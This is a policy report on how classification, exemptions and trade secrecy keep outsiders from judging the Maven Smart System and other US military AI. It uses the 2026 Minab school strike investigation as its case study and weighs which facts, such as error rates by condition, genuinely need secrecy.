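# Classification and Secrecy as Barriers to Outside Scrutiny of Military AI

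## What does military secrecy hide about AI systems?

Armed forces and intelligence services use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in drone video, sort intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. Most of the evidence about how well these systems work is secret. Most of the public record concerns the United States, where this secrecy comes partly from classification, the rules that decide who may see sensitive government information, and partly from exemptions that excuse military and intelligence agencies from disclosure rules binding the rest of the government. Both limit scrutiny by anyone independent of the chain of command that builds, buys or uses a system. These outsiders include legislators, auditors, judges, researchers and reporters, and often the company that made the AI model.

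Officials often discuss military AI, and the best-known American system, the Maven Smart System, has featured in congressional testimony, video demonstrations and a book. But officials have disclosed a lot about its speed and scale and very little about its mistakes.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The US military uses Maven, a platform built by the data company Palantir, to combine sensor and intelligence data and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to have software search drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google worked on the project first and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The fullest plain account of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Even that account relies in places on Palantir documents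 that the public cannot read.

In rough outline, planning a strike in Maven begins with a map on which the platform combines drone video, satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding the platform 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models scan the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. The user then selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could hit it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system can then review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

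Since late 2024 Maven has also contained a large language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. Analysts can use it to ask questions about the data in ordinary language or to look for patterns across thousands of detections. The first model used was Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 the company and the Pentagon fell out over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and DefenseScoop reported that the department was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October. CSIS could not determine which other company's model, if any, would become available in Maven.

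Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made the official case for Maven to a House subcommittee in May 2026. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) says that Maven and a companion data platform enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere it gives the reduction as "weeks to hours", apparently for a different step, and it defines neither timeline. Stanley also wrote that AI is often more accurate than an analyst working alone, but he gave no error rate.

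Even the number of users is hard to determine. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, cited more than 25,000 accounts in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), broadcast at the end of March. Six weeks later Stanley put the figure at over 50,000 users, while CSIS, extrapolating from Palantir's claims about growth, estimated roughly 80,000. These figures may measure different things, but outsiders have no way to check.

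### How information becomes classified

The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), which President Obama signed that December as Executive Order 13526, sets the basic rules for classification. It allows an official with written authority to make an "original" classification, the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. The government must own, produce or control the information, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. Two of these, "military plans, weapons systems, or operations" and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, closely fit military AI.

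Officials classify information as Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. If they have significant doubt about the level, they must choose the lower one, and if they have significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all, they must leave it unclassified.

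Most government employees and contractors never make an original classification decision. They classify "derivatively", by copying the marking from a source document or following a classification guide, which lists what a program must protect and for how long. If an official decides that the weather conditions in which Maven's detectors fail are Secret and puts that in the guide, any engineer who later mentions them in a test report or a slide must mark that passage Secret, even if she disagrees. One decision early in a program's life can therefore make years of later evidence classified. The order encourages the engineer to challenge the decision through internal channels, but only authorized holders of the information have that right.

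The order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. They may still classify embarrassing information if they have a legitimate reason. For example, a list of the conditions in which a target detector fails would embarrass the program office, but an official may classify it because it would also help an enemy hide a missile launcher. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. A hundred unclassified trouble reports could therefore become a Secret document when sorted by terrain.

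A security clearance alone does not give a person access to classified information. The person must have a favorable eligibility decision, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", which the White House order defines as a determination within the executive branch that the person requires specific information for an authorized governmental function. A professor with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to see Maven's test data unless someone in the government decides that she needs it.

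Special access programs restrict access more than is normal for their classification level and admit only people on a named list. The heads or principal deputies of a few departments may create one if a statute requires it, or if they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary access rules are insufficient. If a program is extraordinarily sensitive, the agency head may exclude all staff of the Information Security Oversight Office except its director, even though that office, part of the National Archives, oversees the classification system.

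Controlled unclassified information ranks below all of this, but law or policy still restricts its release. It typically includes export-controlled technical data and contractors' proprietary information. More people can work with it because it requires no security clearance, but an agency can still withhold a test report from the public without classifying it.

Military networks follow these divisions. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Marines could previously use Maven only in selected units and only on SIPRNet, the military's network for information up to Secret. Under an agreement dated October 1, 2026, every Marine command may use it on any applicable network. The agreement greatly expands access within the military but gives no access to outsiders.

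### What an outsider would need to see

A competent reviewer would first ask for the exact model version, because test results for one version may not hold for the next. She would also ask about the intended use, since software good enough to suggest where an analyst should look may be too unreliable to nominate targets. Finally, she would ask for test results and for error rates broken down by condition.

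The breakdown matters because an average can hide a high error rate in one setting. Suppose developers test a detector on 1,000 images, 900 of open desert and 100 of city streets, and it mislabels 2% of the desert images and 30% of the city ones. That is 18 desert errors and 30 city errors, so the developers can truthfully report an overall error rate of 4.8%. A commander fighting in a city would be relying on a tool that is wrong about 30% of the time.

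A similar problem arose in Project Maven's early years. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft at one point limited its algorithms to two categories, people and vehicles, because finer ones were too hard for them. The aim had been to tell men, women and children apart, which a system that labels everybody "person" cannot do. Manson stresses that the case is old and that the algorithms have since improved. The public cannot tell by how much, and it knows of the early failure only because she spent years interviewing the people involved.

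Officials maintain that humans review every target, but Klare cites Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who fears that approval could become a formality as people defer to the machine. Operator logs would do much to settle this dispute if they recorded how long each reviewer looked and how often reviewers rejected the software's suggestion. Incident reports would show what happened when the process failed, which investigators are trying to establish for the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

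The table lists the usual barrier to each kind of evidence. The executive order does not mention AI, so these pairings are inferences from its categories and from ordinary contracting practice.

| Evidence | Usual barrier | What is public about Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Vendor's trade secrecy and contract terms; classification if the version reveals a capability | Names of some suppliers, including Anthropic until 2026 |
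| Intended use | Classification of plans and operations | General functions, from demonstrations and testimony |
| Test results | Classification of capabilities, or controlled unclassified information | Speed and staffing in exercises |
| Error rates by condition | Classification of vulnerabilities | No rates in Stanley's testimony; early failures through Manson's interviews |
| Operator logs | Classification of operations and intelligence sources; need to know | Totals, such as users and targets struck |
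| Incident reports | Classification of operations; limits on releasing investigations | Preliminary findings on Minab, through the press |

According to CSIS, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 people. The comparison shows a large saving in labor, but not whether the 20 people chose their targets well.

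Better evidence may now exist inside the government. In March 2026, when American forces were already using Maven in a war, the deputy secretary of defense signed a memo ordering that it become a program of record, a formal acquisition program with its own place in the budget. According to Bloomberg (2026), the memo said this would enable rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability for performance.

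### The exemptions from civilian rules

The government has written down what it thinks the public should know about civilian agencies' use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) directs each agency to list its AI uses and publish those it can release. Agencies are to report the vendor, the system's outputs and the data used to train or evaluate it. For deployed uses with serious effects on people's rights or safety, they are also to report whether anyone tested the system beforehand, whether it was independently reviewed and whether it has a fail-safe. They do not have to report error rates, so even full compliance would not give the reviewer described above everything she needs, though she would learn more than she can about Maven.

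The 2025 federal inventory of AI uses covers 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies leave out their national-security uses. The gap also affects official auditors. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied generative AI at 12 agencies, it had inventories from all but the Defense Department.

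*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, requires agencies to test high-impact AI and assess its effects before deployment. These safeguards have a separate exemption for AI that is part of a "national security system", a category that clearly includes Maven. In federal law, the term roughly means a system that serves intelligence work, military command or weapons, or that handles classified information.

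The exemption from the safeguards applies to individual systems, so a Pentagon tool for ordinary office business still falls under M-25-21. The inventory exemption covers the whole department, including its office tools, whether or not they are classified. Even if the Marines now run some of Maven on unclassified networks, it stays off the public inventory.

In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) was meant to give national-security AI its own rules. It provided for a list of prohibited uses, a list of high-impact uses, and minimum practices such as risk assessments before deployment.

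President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The replacement requires AI to be reliable and controllable and its use to respect civil liberties, and it makes commanders and agency heads accountable for this. It left the details to a classified annex and a governance policy with reporting requirements, both due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026.

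Readers disagree about whether the new memorandum loosens or tightens limits on AI. The privacy group EPIC gives its view in the title of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), whereas Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts the memorandum as one of two directives that signal a more cautious stance. The text alone cannot settle the matter because much depends on the later documents, one of which is secret by design.

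### The double black box

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks describes national-security decision-making as one black box. Extensive classification closes it to outsiders, Congress is short of staff and expertise, and courts mostly defer to the executive. AI is a second black box, because users and even programmers generally cannot see why a system produced a given recommendation. When national-security officials rely on AI, overseers have a harder time checking decisions that the officials themselves do not fully understand.

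Deeks describes four ways AI makes secret government activity harder to oversee. Overseers already struggle to spot unlawful activity, and now must also ask whether a particular AI tool complies with the law. They already struggle to judge whether a secret policy was wise, and now also need to know how good the predictions behind it were. Blame is harder to assign when an algorithm made a significant error. Officials can already avoid defending a decision because it is classified, and now they may be unable to explain it even in private. Without assuming bad faith, Deeks worries that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, which outsiders with different aims help to correct.

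The image of two boxes is useful, but for many purposes the model's opacity is easier to get past than the secrecy around it. A reviewer can count how often a detector mistakes a bus for a launcher without knowing why it does so. Under the civilian rules in Vought's memorandum, an agency without access to a model's code or data must still test it, for instance by querying it and observing the outputs. A model's opacity is therefore a poor excuse for missing error rates, and outsiders can't obtain Maven's mostly because of secrecy.

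Trade secrecy is another obstacle, which people often confuse with classification. The government owns Maven, according to Terrill, but Palantir built it and says it runs on the company's own platform. A company may keep its code and training methods from competitors whether or not the military uses them, but the executive order on classification forbids classifying information to restrain competition. Vought lists intellectual property, contractual obligations and classification law as separate reasons why an agency might not release AI code.

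Classification, vendors' rights over their code, and the difficulty of explaining the software's output are separate obstacles, and each needs its own remedy. The government does not gain the right to publish a vendor's code by declassifying a test report. Even if a contract secures the code, investigators still need clearance to read the operator logs. An investigator with the logs, the code and every clearance she requested may still be unable to explain why the software put a yellow box around a particular building.

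## What has been withheld about AI in the Minab school strike?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Nearly all the evidence points to an American Tomahawk cruise missile. US forces were using the Maven Smart System to pick out and rank targets in the campaign, so reporters and legislators soon asked whether AI had played a part. A military investigator reportedly submitted findings in April, but the Pentagon has published none of them. Most of what outsiders know about AI's role comes from anonymous sources.

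### The strike and the death toll

The school stood on land that had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) showed that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers were gone, and the school had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, found that staff called parents to collect their children after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran. Some children were still waiting when the missiles hit. The AP could not establish how many missiles struck the school.

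Estimates of the dead range from 156 to about 180. The lowest is the Minab prosecutor's final count, reported in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) by Crust News, a small partisan outlet. That count consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths according to the AP, but 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people, according to CNN. Reuters reports that Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175. The lower figures seem the most reliable, because Airwars identified its 157 victims by name and the prosecutor's total is only one lower.

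### Nine months of investigation

- **March 4.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department was investigating.
- **March 11.** The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and had relied on outdated targeting data. NPR reported the same day, in a story carried as OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), that a formal investigation had begun and would probably take months.
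- **March 27.** In a letter from the Office of Senator Warnock (2026), more than 20 senators asked the Senate Armed Services Committee to hold its own investigation and a public hearing. They wanted to know how the military chose the target, "including any role artificial intelligence played".
- **April.** A general from outside Central Command, which was running the war, gave it an initial version of the investigative report, according to lawmakers.
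- **May 19.** Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) recorded.
- **June 10.** The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would cut most of Hegseth's travel money until he handed over the investigation.
- **July 13.** In a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), 25 senators demanded the complete report, and an unclassified version fit for the public, within a week. The Pentagon's answer to reporters was that the investigation was ongoing, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.
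- **September.** Bloomberg published an account of the findings from officials familiar with them. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.
- **October 15.** Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report until after the midterm elections on November 3 at the earliest. Crust News relayed the story.
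- **Early December.** The elections were a month past, and there was no sign that the Pentagon had released the report.

For comparison, the AP notes that when an American missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

A US official told CNN that the delay arose because Central Command needed to look further into the April findings, since the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. The first two ask basic questions, such as whether the missile hit the intended target, and analysts had finished them within a week. In the third, analysts usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency review all the relevant imagery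 and intelligence. By early July, nobody had ordered this third stage. The official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it, but another source told CNN that the two could have run at the same time.

Cohen's sources also said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with people involved in the strike, so only a handful of officers could read them. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran might have used the interviews to avoid a second mistake. If the sources are right, secrecy kept the lessons from much of the military as well as from Congress.

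Senators used the travel provision to press for the Minab investigation. *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the provision would limit Hegseth's travel funding to 25% of the usual amount until the committee received that investigation, the investigations of three 2025 strikes in Yemen, and other overdue material. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9. *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) interprets the threat as a sign of frustration in both parties.

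The provision is weaker than it sounds. It has no force unless it survives into the final act, and it requires only delivery to the committee. Hegseth could comply by sending a classified copy, which would leave the public no better informed. This is a real possibility. Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*, a repost of an NBC News story from June, warned that classifying the investigation would greatly curtail access to it.

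### What officials have confirmed

Officials have confirmed an investigation on the record. Cooper testified that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. Klare reports that senior officials have also acknowledged that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets in the Iran campaign as a whole, but that does not establish that Maven had anything to do with the Minab strike.

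The US government has not clearly admitted even that it was responsible for the strike. President Trump blamed Iran in March. On June 17 he said that "nobody did that on purpose", and a week later he said he did not think the United States had done it. In July he said old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused it, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Hegseth's office had referred a question about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation.

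The claims about outdated data, ignored warnings and reliance on AI all come from unnamed officials or people briefed on the inquiry. The claim about outdated data is fairly secure, because several news organizations have independently reported it and satellite images anyone can buy show that the site had changed. Much less evidence supports the claims about AI. No outsider knows whether Maven recommended the school as a target, whether a language model summarized the file on it, or what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens.

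### How a school stayed on the target list

In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Analysts looked at the site several more times after 2019, but nobody corrected the official record.

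When war came, the DIA passed Central Command a record that labeled the school a military target, and officers there used it to produce coordinates for a missile. Someone could have caught the error at several points. According to The New York Times, intelligence officers are supposed to check older DIA data against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which supplies and examines satellite pictures. US doctrine also provides for "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command vetted the target.

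CNN's sources add that the databases contained warnings that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, but that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings flagged only the age of the information, unlike the analyst's note, which identified a school and which the people developing targets apparently never saw. If both reports are true, the commanders may not have known that they were approving a strike on a school, but they had reason to know that their records could be wrong.

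Secrecy explains only part of the failure to prevent the strike. In 2020, GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the targeting database, according to The Decoder. Outsiders could see the general problem six years before the strike, but the old database was still in use. Secrecy hid which targets depended on bad records, and a reviewer would have needed that information to save the school.

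### Did AI contribute?

Early reporting mostly suggested that AI was not to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-crunching programs were responsible, but that this was unlikely. They suspected ordinary human error. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported the same conclusion from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. He argues that military AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that had probably been on Central Command's target list since well before the war.

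Albergotti suggests that AI might have prevented the strike. Computer-vision software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and it could have detected the new walls and the separate entrance. But human reviewers had to request that comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone did. An internet search might also have revealed the school.

In September, Bloomberg gave a quite different account, in which officials familiar with the findings described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). By October, Bloomberg was reporting that the investigation itself had found an "overreliance on AI", according to Crust News.

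Staff cuts are another suspected cause. Hegseth had sharply reduced the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office Congress told the Pentagon to create in 2022. ProPublica reported that the department had dissolved its civilian protection mission and forced out Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist who worked at the center. Bryant told the AP that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places the military must not strike. People in the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

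These explanations can all be true at once. If the DIA's record was wrong before any AI system used it, Maven would have received data that labeled the school as a naval facility. It could then have ranked the target and matched it with a missile as designed. The software would not have caused the original mistake, but it could have helped planners work so fast that nobody caught it.

Some arithmetic shows why speed matters. Earlier press reports, which The Decoder repeats, said that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti writes that human reviewers would have looked over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If ten teams checked 1,000 targets over 48 hours without a break, they would have just under 29 minutes for each, enough to look at a recent photograph but perhaps not enough to track down the contents of a 2019 note in another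 system. Three teams would have under nine minutes. The real number of teams is secret, and so is the time they spent on the school.

Even the figure of 1,000 is uncertain. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Whether a point of interest counts as a suggested target may depend on how the terms are defined, and no official has defined them.

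The September account probably deserves more weight on what the investigation concluded, because Albergotti's sources spoke before the investigator had submitted a report. But "overreliance" is vague. It might mean that officers trusted a recommendation they should have checked, or only that they used fast software and skipped steps that didn't involve it. Anonymous sources may also have interests to protect. Investigators were examining the work of Central Command, the DIA and the NGA, and The New York Times describes Maven as the NGA's system. A source responsible for either the software or the database might well prefer to blame the other.

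What the military should fix depends on the answer. Connecting the databases would largely solve the problem if an old record was the only cause. But if planners were approving targets too quickly to check them, they would miss the next bad record too.

### The records that would settle it

Government files should contain most of the evidence needed to choose between these accounts. The table lists the main records. Where no one has publicly identified who holds a record, the entry is an inference from the agencies' reported roles.

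| Record | What it would show | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| The target's database entry and its history of edits | Whether the error came before any use of AI, and what warnings the entry carried | DIA |
| The 2019 note and the log of who opened it | Whether anyone developing targets could have seen it | The intelligence agency that ran the tool |
| Maven's logs for the target | Whether software recommended or ranked the site, and how long people spent reviewing it | Central Command and the NGA |
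| Claude's inputs and outputs about the site | Whether the model summarized outdated material or left out a warning | The military operators of the classified network |
| Requests for new imagery or automated image comparison | Whether anyone used the software that might have spotted the school | Central Command and the NGA |
| Target vetting and legal review files | Which checks people carried out and who approved the result | Central Command |
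| The investigative report and interviews | What investigators meant by reliance on AI | Central Command and Hegseth's office |

Anthropic is missing from the last column because it has said it does not know how the military used Claude. A full DIA assessment of the strike is also missing because, as of early July, nobody had asked for one.

Releasing the investigative report would help a great deal, but it might not show what role AI played. The report could list overreliance on AI as a cause in a single sentence, without quoting a log or naming a model. In their July letter, the senators asked for the complete investigation, a public version, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing. They mentioned databases and "technical safeguards" but not AI, which was asked about directly in the March letter. The travel provision, as Stassis describes it, does not require Maven's logs either. Even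 if Hegseth met both demands in full, Congress might still need a separate request to learn what the software did.

### What the military has to report

Section 1057 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2018 requires the Pentagon to report each May 1 on operations in the previous year that killed or injured civilians, or probably did. For each operation, the Pentagon must give the date, place, type of operation and estimated casualties. The main report is supposed to be public, but it may have a classified annex, and the defense secretary may block publication by certifying that it would threaten national security. The requirement expires unless Congress renews it. If it is still in force on May 1, 2027, the report due that day should include the Minab strike.

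That report could meet every legal requirement without mentioning AI. The law requires an account of what happened and how many people died, but not of whether software recommended the target, which version was running, or whether anyone overrode it. Someone could read several years of these reports without learning whether strikes planned with AI harm more or fewer civilians than other strikes.

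Neither Congress nor the White House appears to have created a general duty to tell the public about failures of military AI. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires regular reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Maven falls outside that category as long as people approve its targets, and a list of approved weapons does not record their errors. The reporting requirements in the governance policy that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could eventually cover AI failures, but the reports might stay inside the government.

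The few public figures on Maven's accuracy came out through the press. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%. The numbers are old, and the software may have improved a lot since then. They also have little bearing on Minab, where the building was already in a database and the reported mistake was about what the building was used for.

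Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which cause some horrific accidents but which he considers safer than human drivers overall. Outsiders can test that claim for cars. Since 2021 the US highway safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and researchers can compare the crashes with the miles driven. To do the same for Maven, researchers would need to know how many strikes it helped plan and how many went wrong. The Pentagon has released a version of the first number, the more than 13,000 targets in Stanley's testimony, but not the second.

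## How much of the secrecy is necessary?

The main argument for secrecy is that opponents would study a list of Maven's failures to cause more of them. Carmakers, by contrast, can report their crashes because hardly anyone is trying to make the cars crash. This argument for secrecy is much stronger for some facts than for others.

### What an enemy could do with an error rate

Suppose a detector finds 90% of missile launchers on bare ground but only 30% in snow. Any competent enemy officer would guess that snow helps him hide. With these figures, he can also judge how much it helps, and so whether it is worth delaying a move until it snows. If he also learns that the software often mistakes snow-covered trucks for launchers, he knows he can use those trucks as decoys.

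The error rate in snow is therefore a legitimate secret as long as the weakness lasts, which may not be long. A developer might retrain a detector within months, but the White House's 2009 order classifies information for ten years by default. The order also lets officials tie declassification to an event. They could choose the day the military retires the faulty version, provided its successor doesn't share the fault.

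The overall error rate is far less useful to the enemy officer, because an average of 4.8% across all settings would not help him choose where to hide. It might help him decide whether countermeasures are worth the money, but that is a modest benefit. Stanley has also weakened the case for secrecy by telling Congress that AI is often more accurate than an analyst working alone. If the Pentagon can safely make that comparison in public, publishing a rounded figure to support it seems unlikely to do harm.

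An enemy learns almost nothing from knowing that a test has taken place, unless the whole program is secret. Knowing about a test in advance is more useful, because the enemy could point sensors at the test range. In early 2018, military officials classified previously unclassified information about upcoming missile-defense flight tests, as the Federation of American Scientists noted.

Training data may deserve the most protection. The sharpness and angle of an image can reveal what a satellite or drone can see, and a labeled collection shows which of an enemy's vehicles the United States has photographed and which it has missed. This is a reason to withhold the images, but not the error rate of a system trained on them, because the error rate doesn't reveal the images.

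### The mosaic argument

Officials also argue that facts that are harmless separately can do damage when combined. The detector described earlier, tested on 900 desert images and 100 city ones, shows how this could happen. Suppose the program publishes the overall error rate of 4.8%, an engineer mentions at a conference that nine-tenths of the test images showed desert, and a sales brochure lists a 2% error rate for those images. Nobody has disclosed the city error rate, but an enemy can now calculate it. The desert images account for 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 percentage points of the total, so the remaining 3 points must come from the one-tenth of images that show cities. The city error rate is therefore 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30%, and the enemy would know to put launchers in cities.

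Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the idea that harmless facts can be revealing when combined uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument for secrecy. The argument has no natural limit, because an official can say that any fact might reveal something sensitive in combination with others without saying what it would reveal. David Pozen judged the theory "essentially valid" in a 2005 study but found that agencies had applied it in ways nobody could disprove, according to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*.

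Jim Mattis, then defense secretary, told a House hearing in 2018 that Americans should know "everything that doesn't give the enemy an advantage". Hardly anything passes that test if every small piece of information counts as an advantage because an enemy could combine it with others.

One remedy would be to require officials who invoke the argument to name the other tiles and show the calculation, at least to a reviewer with a clearance, so that the claim could be tested. The FBI once ran a test called "Operation Mosaic", which its director described in 1982, according to an opinion by federal appeals judge Williams. Another remedy is to publish less precise numbers. If the program had said only that its overall error rate was below 10%, the same calculation would show that the city rate was below 82%, which would not help anyone choose where to park.

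### How much do officials overclassify?

Officials have complained about overclassification for about as long as the modern system has existed. Goitein (2023), in *Modernizing the Government's Classification System*, gave a Senate committee the best-known estimates:

- In 1970 a Defense Science Board task force under Frederick Seitz, a former head of the National Academy of Sciences, said the government could perhaps cut classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90%.
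- Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, thought only 10% of classification was for "legitimate protection of secrets".
- Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, put overclassification at 50% in 2004.

These figures are experienced people's guesses, and repetition has made them sound more certain. In the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Examining the Costs of Overclassification on Transparency and Security* (2017), the record of a December 2016 hearing, the chairman says that estimates range from 50% to 90%, but gives no source or method. Soon afterward Tom Blanton, who directed the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, tells the committee that security officials are wrong "fifty to 90 percent of the time". The high figures are not all independent. Goitein also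 cites a Reagan official who blamed "protection of bureaucratic turf" for as much as 90% of classification, and her footnote shows that this official was McDaniel again.

Actual counts exist, but they don't measure how many classified documents are needlessly secret. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the same hearing that reviewers had fully or partly overturned 411 of 814 challenged classification decisions in 2015. People tend to challenge the decisions that look wrong, so the rate for all documents could be much lower. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents the office's inspectors examined. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which doesn't affect whether a document should be secret.

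Nobody knows how many classification decisions the government now makes. The last published totals are for fiscal year 2017, according to Lauren Harper in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. Officials made 58,501 original decisions that year and 49 million derivative ones, which copy existing markings, or about 840 derivative decisions for each original one. The oversight office then stopped reporting totals because the agencies' data were so poor. It still counts the officials authorized to make original decisions, and there were 1,661 in fiscal 2024. It also collects cost figures. Agencies' reported spending on clearance investigations fell from $1.5 billion in 2021 to about $300 million in 2023 and then rose to $983 million, but the office can't tell whether the spending changed or only the accounting.

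Better record-keeping would not entirely solve the problem, because measuring overclassification requires reviewers who agree on what should be secret. Blanton showed the committee a 1986 memo that the Pentagon had just sent his group. The Pentagon had blacked out the text because it said release would seriously damage national security, but the group already had the full text, which the government had released in 2010. In other cases, he said, the same reviewer had reached opposite conclusions a week apart.

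The evidence supports the claim that overclassification is common, but not any particular percentage. The claim is fairly secure because so many of the people making it have run the classification system. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, made overclassification a priority for 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). Its chair, Mark Angelson, called the system "badly broken" at a public meeting in January 2026 covered by ClearanceJobs. None of the estimates is specific to AI, so outsiders don't know what share of Maven's secrets is unnecessary.

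### Why the incentives favor secrecy

Goitein described eight incentives to overclassify, and most would apply to an engineer writing up a failed test of a target detector. Marking the whole report Secret is quicker than judging each paragraph, and the engineer's colleagues expect it. A marked report looks more important. It keeps rival offices and likely critics away, which helps the project move faster, and it may spare the program some embarrassment. If the engineer leaves out a marking and something goes wrong, she could lose her career.

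An official who overclassifies information runs almost no risk of punishment. William Leonard, a former head of the oversight office, told the House committee that he knew of nobody punished for improperly classifying information, although the White House order treats that as a violation equal to unauthorized disclosure. At the January meeting, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, recalled her training: "You never want to be the gal who underclassifies."

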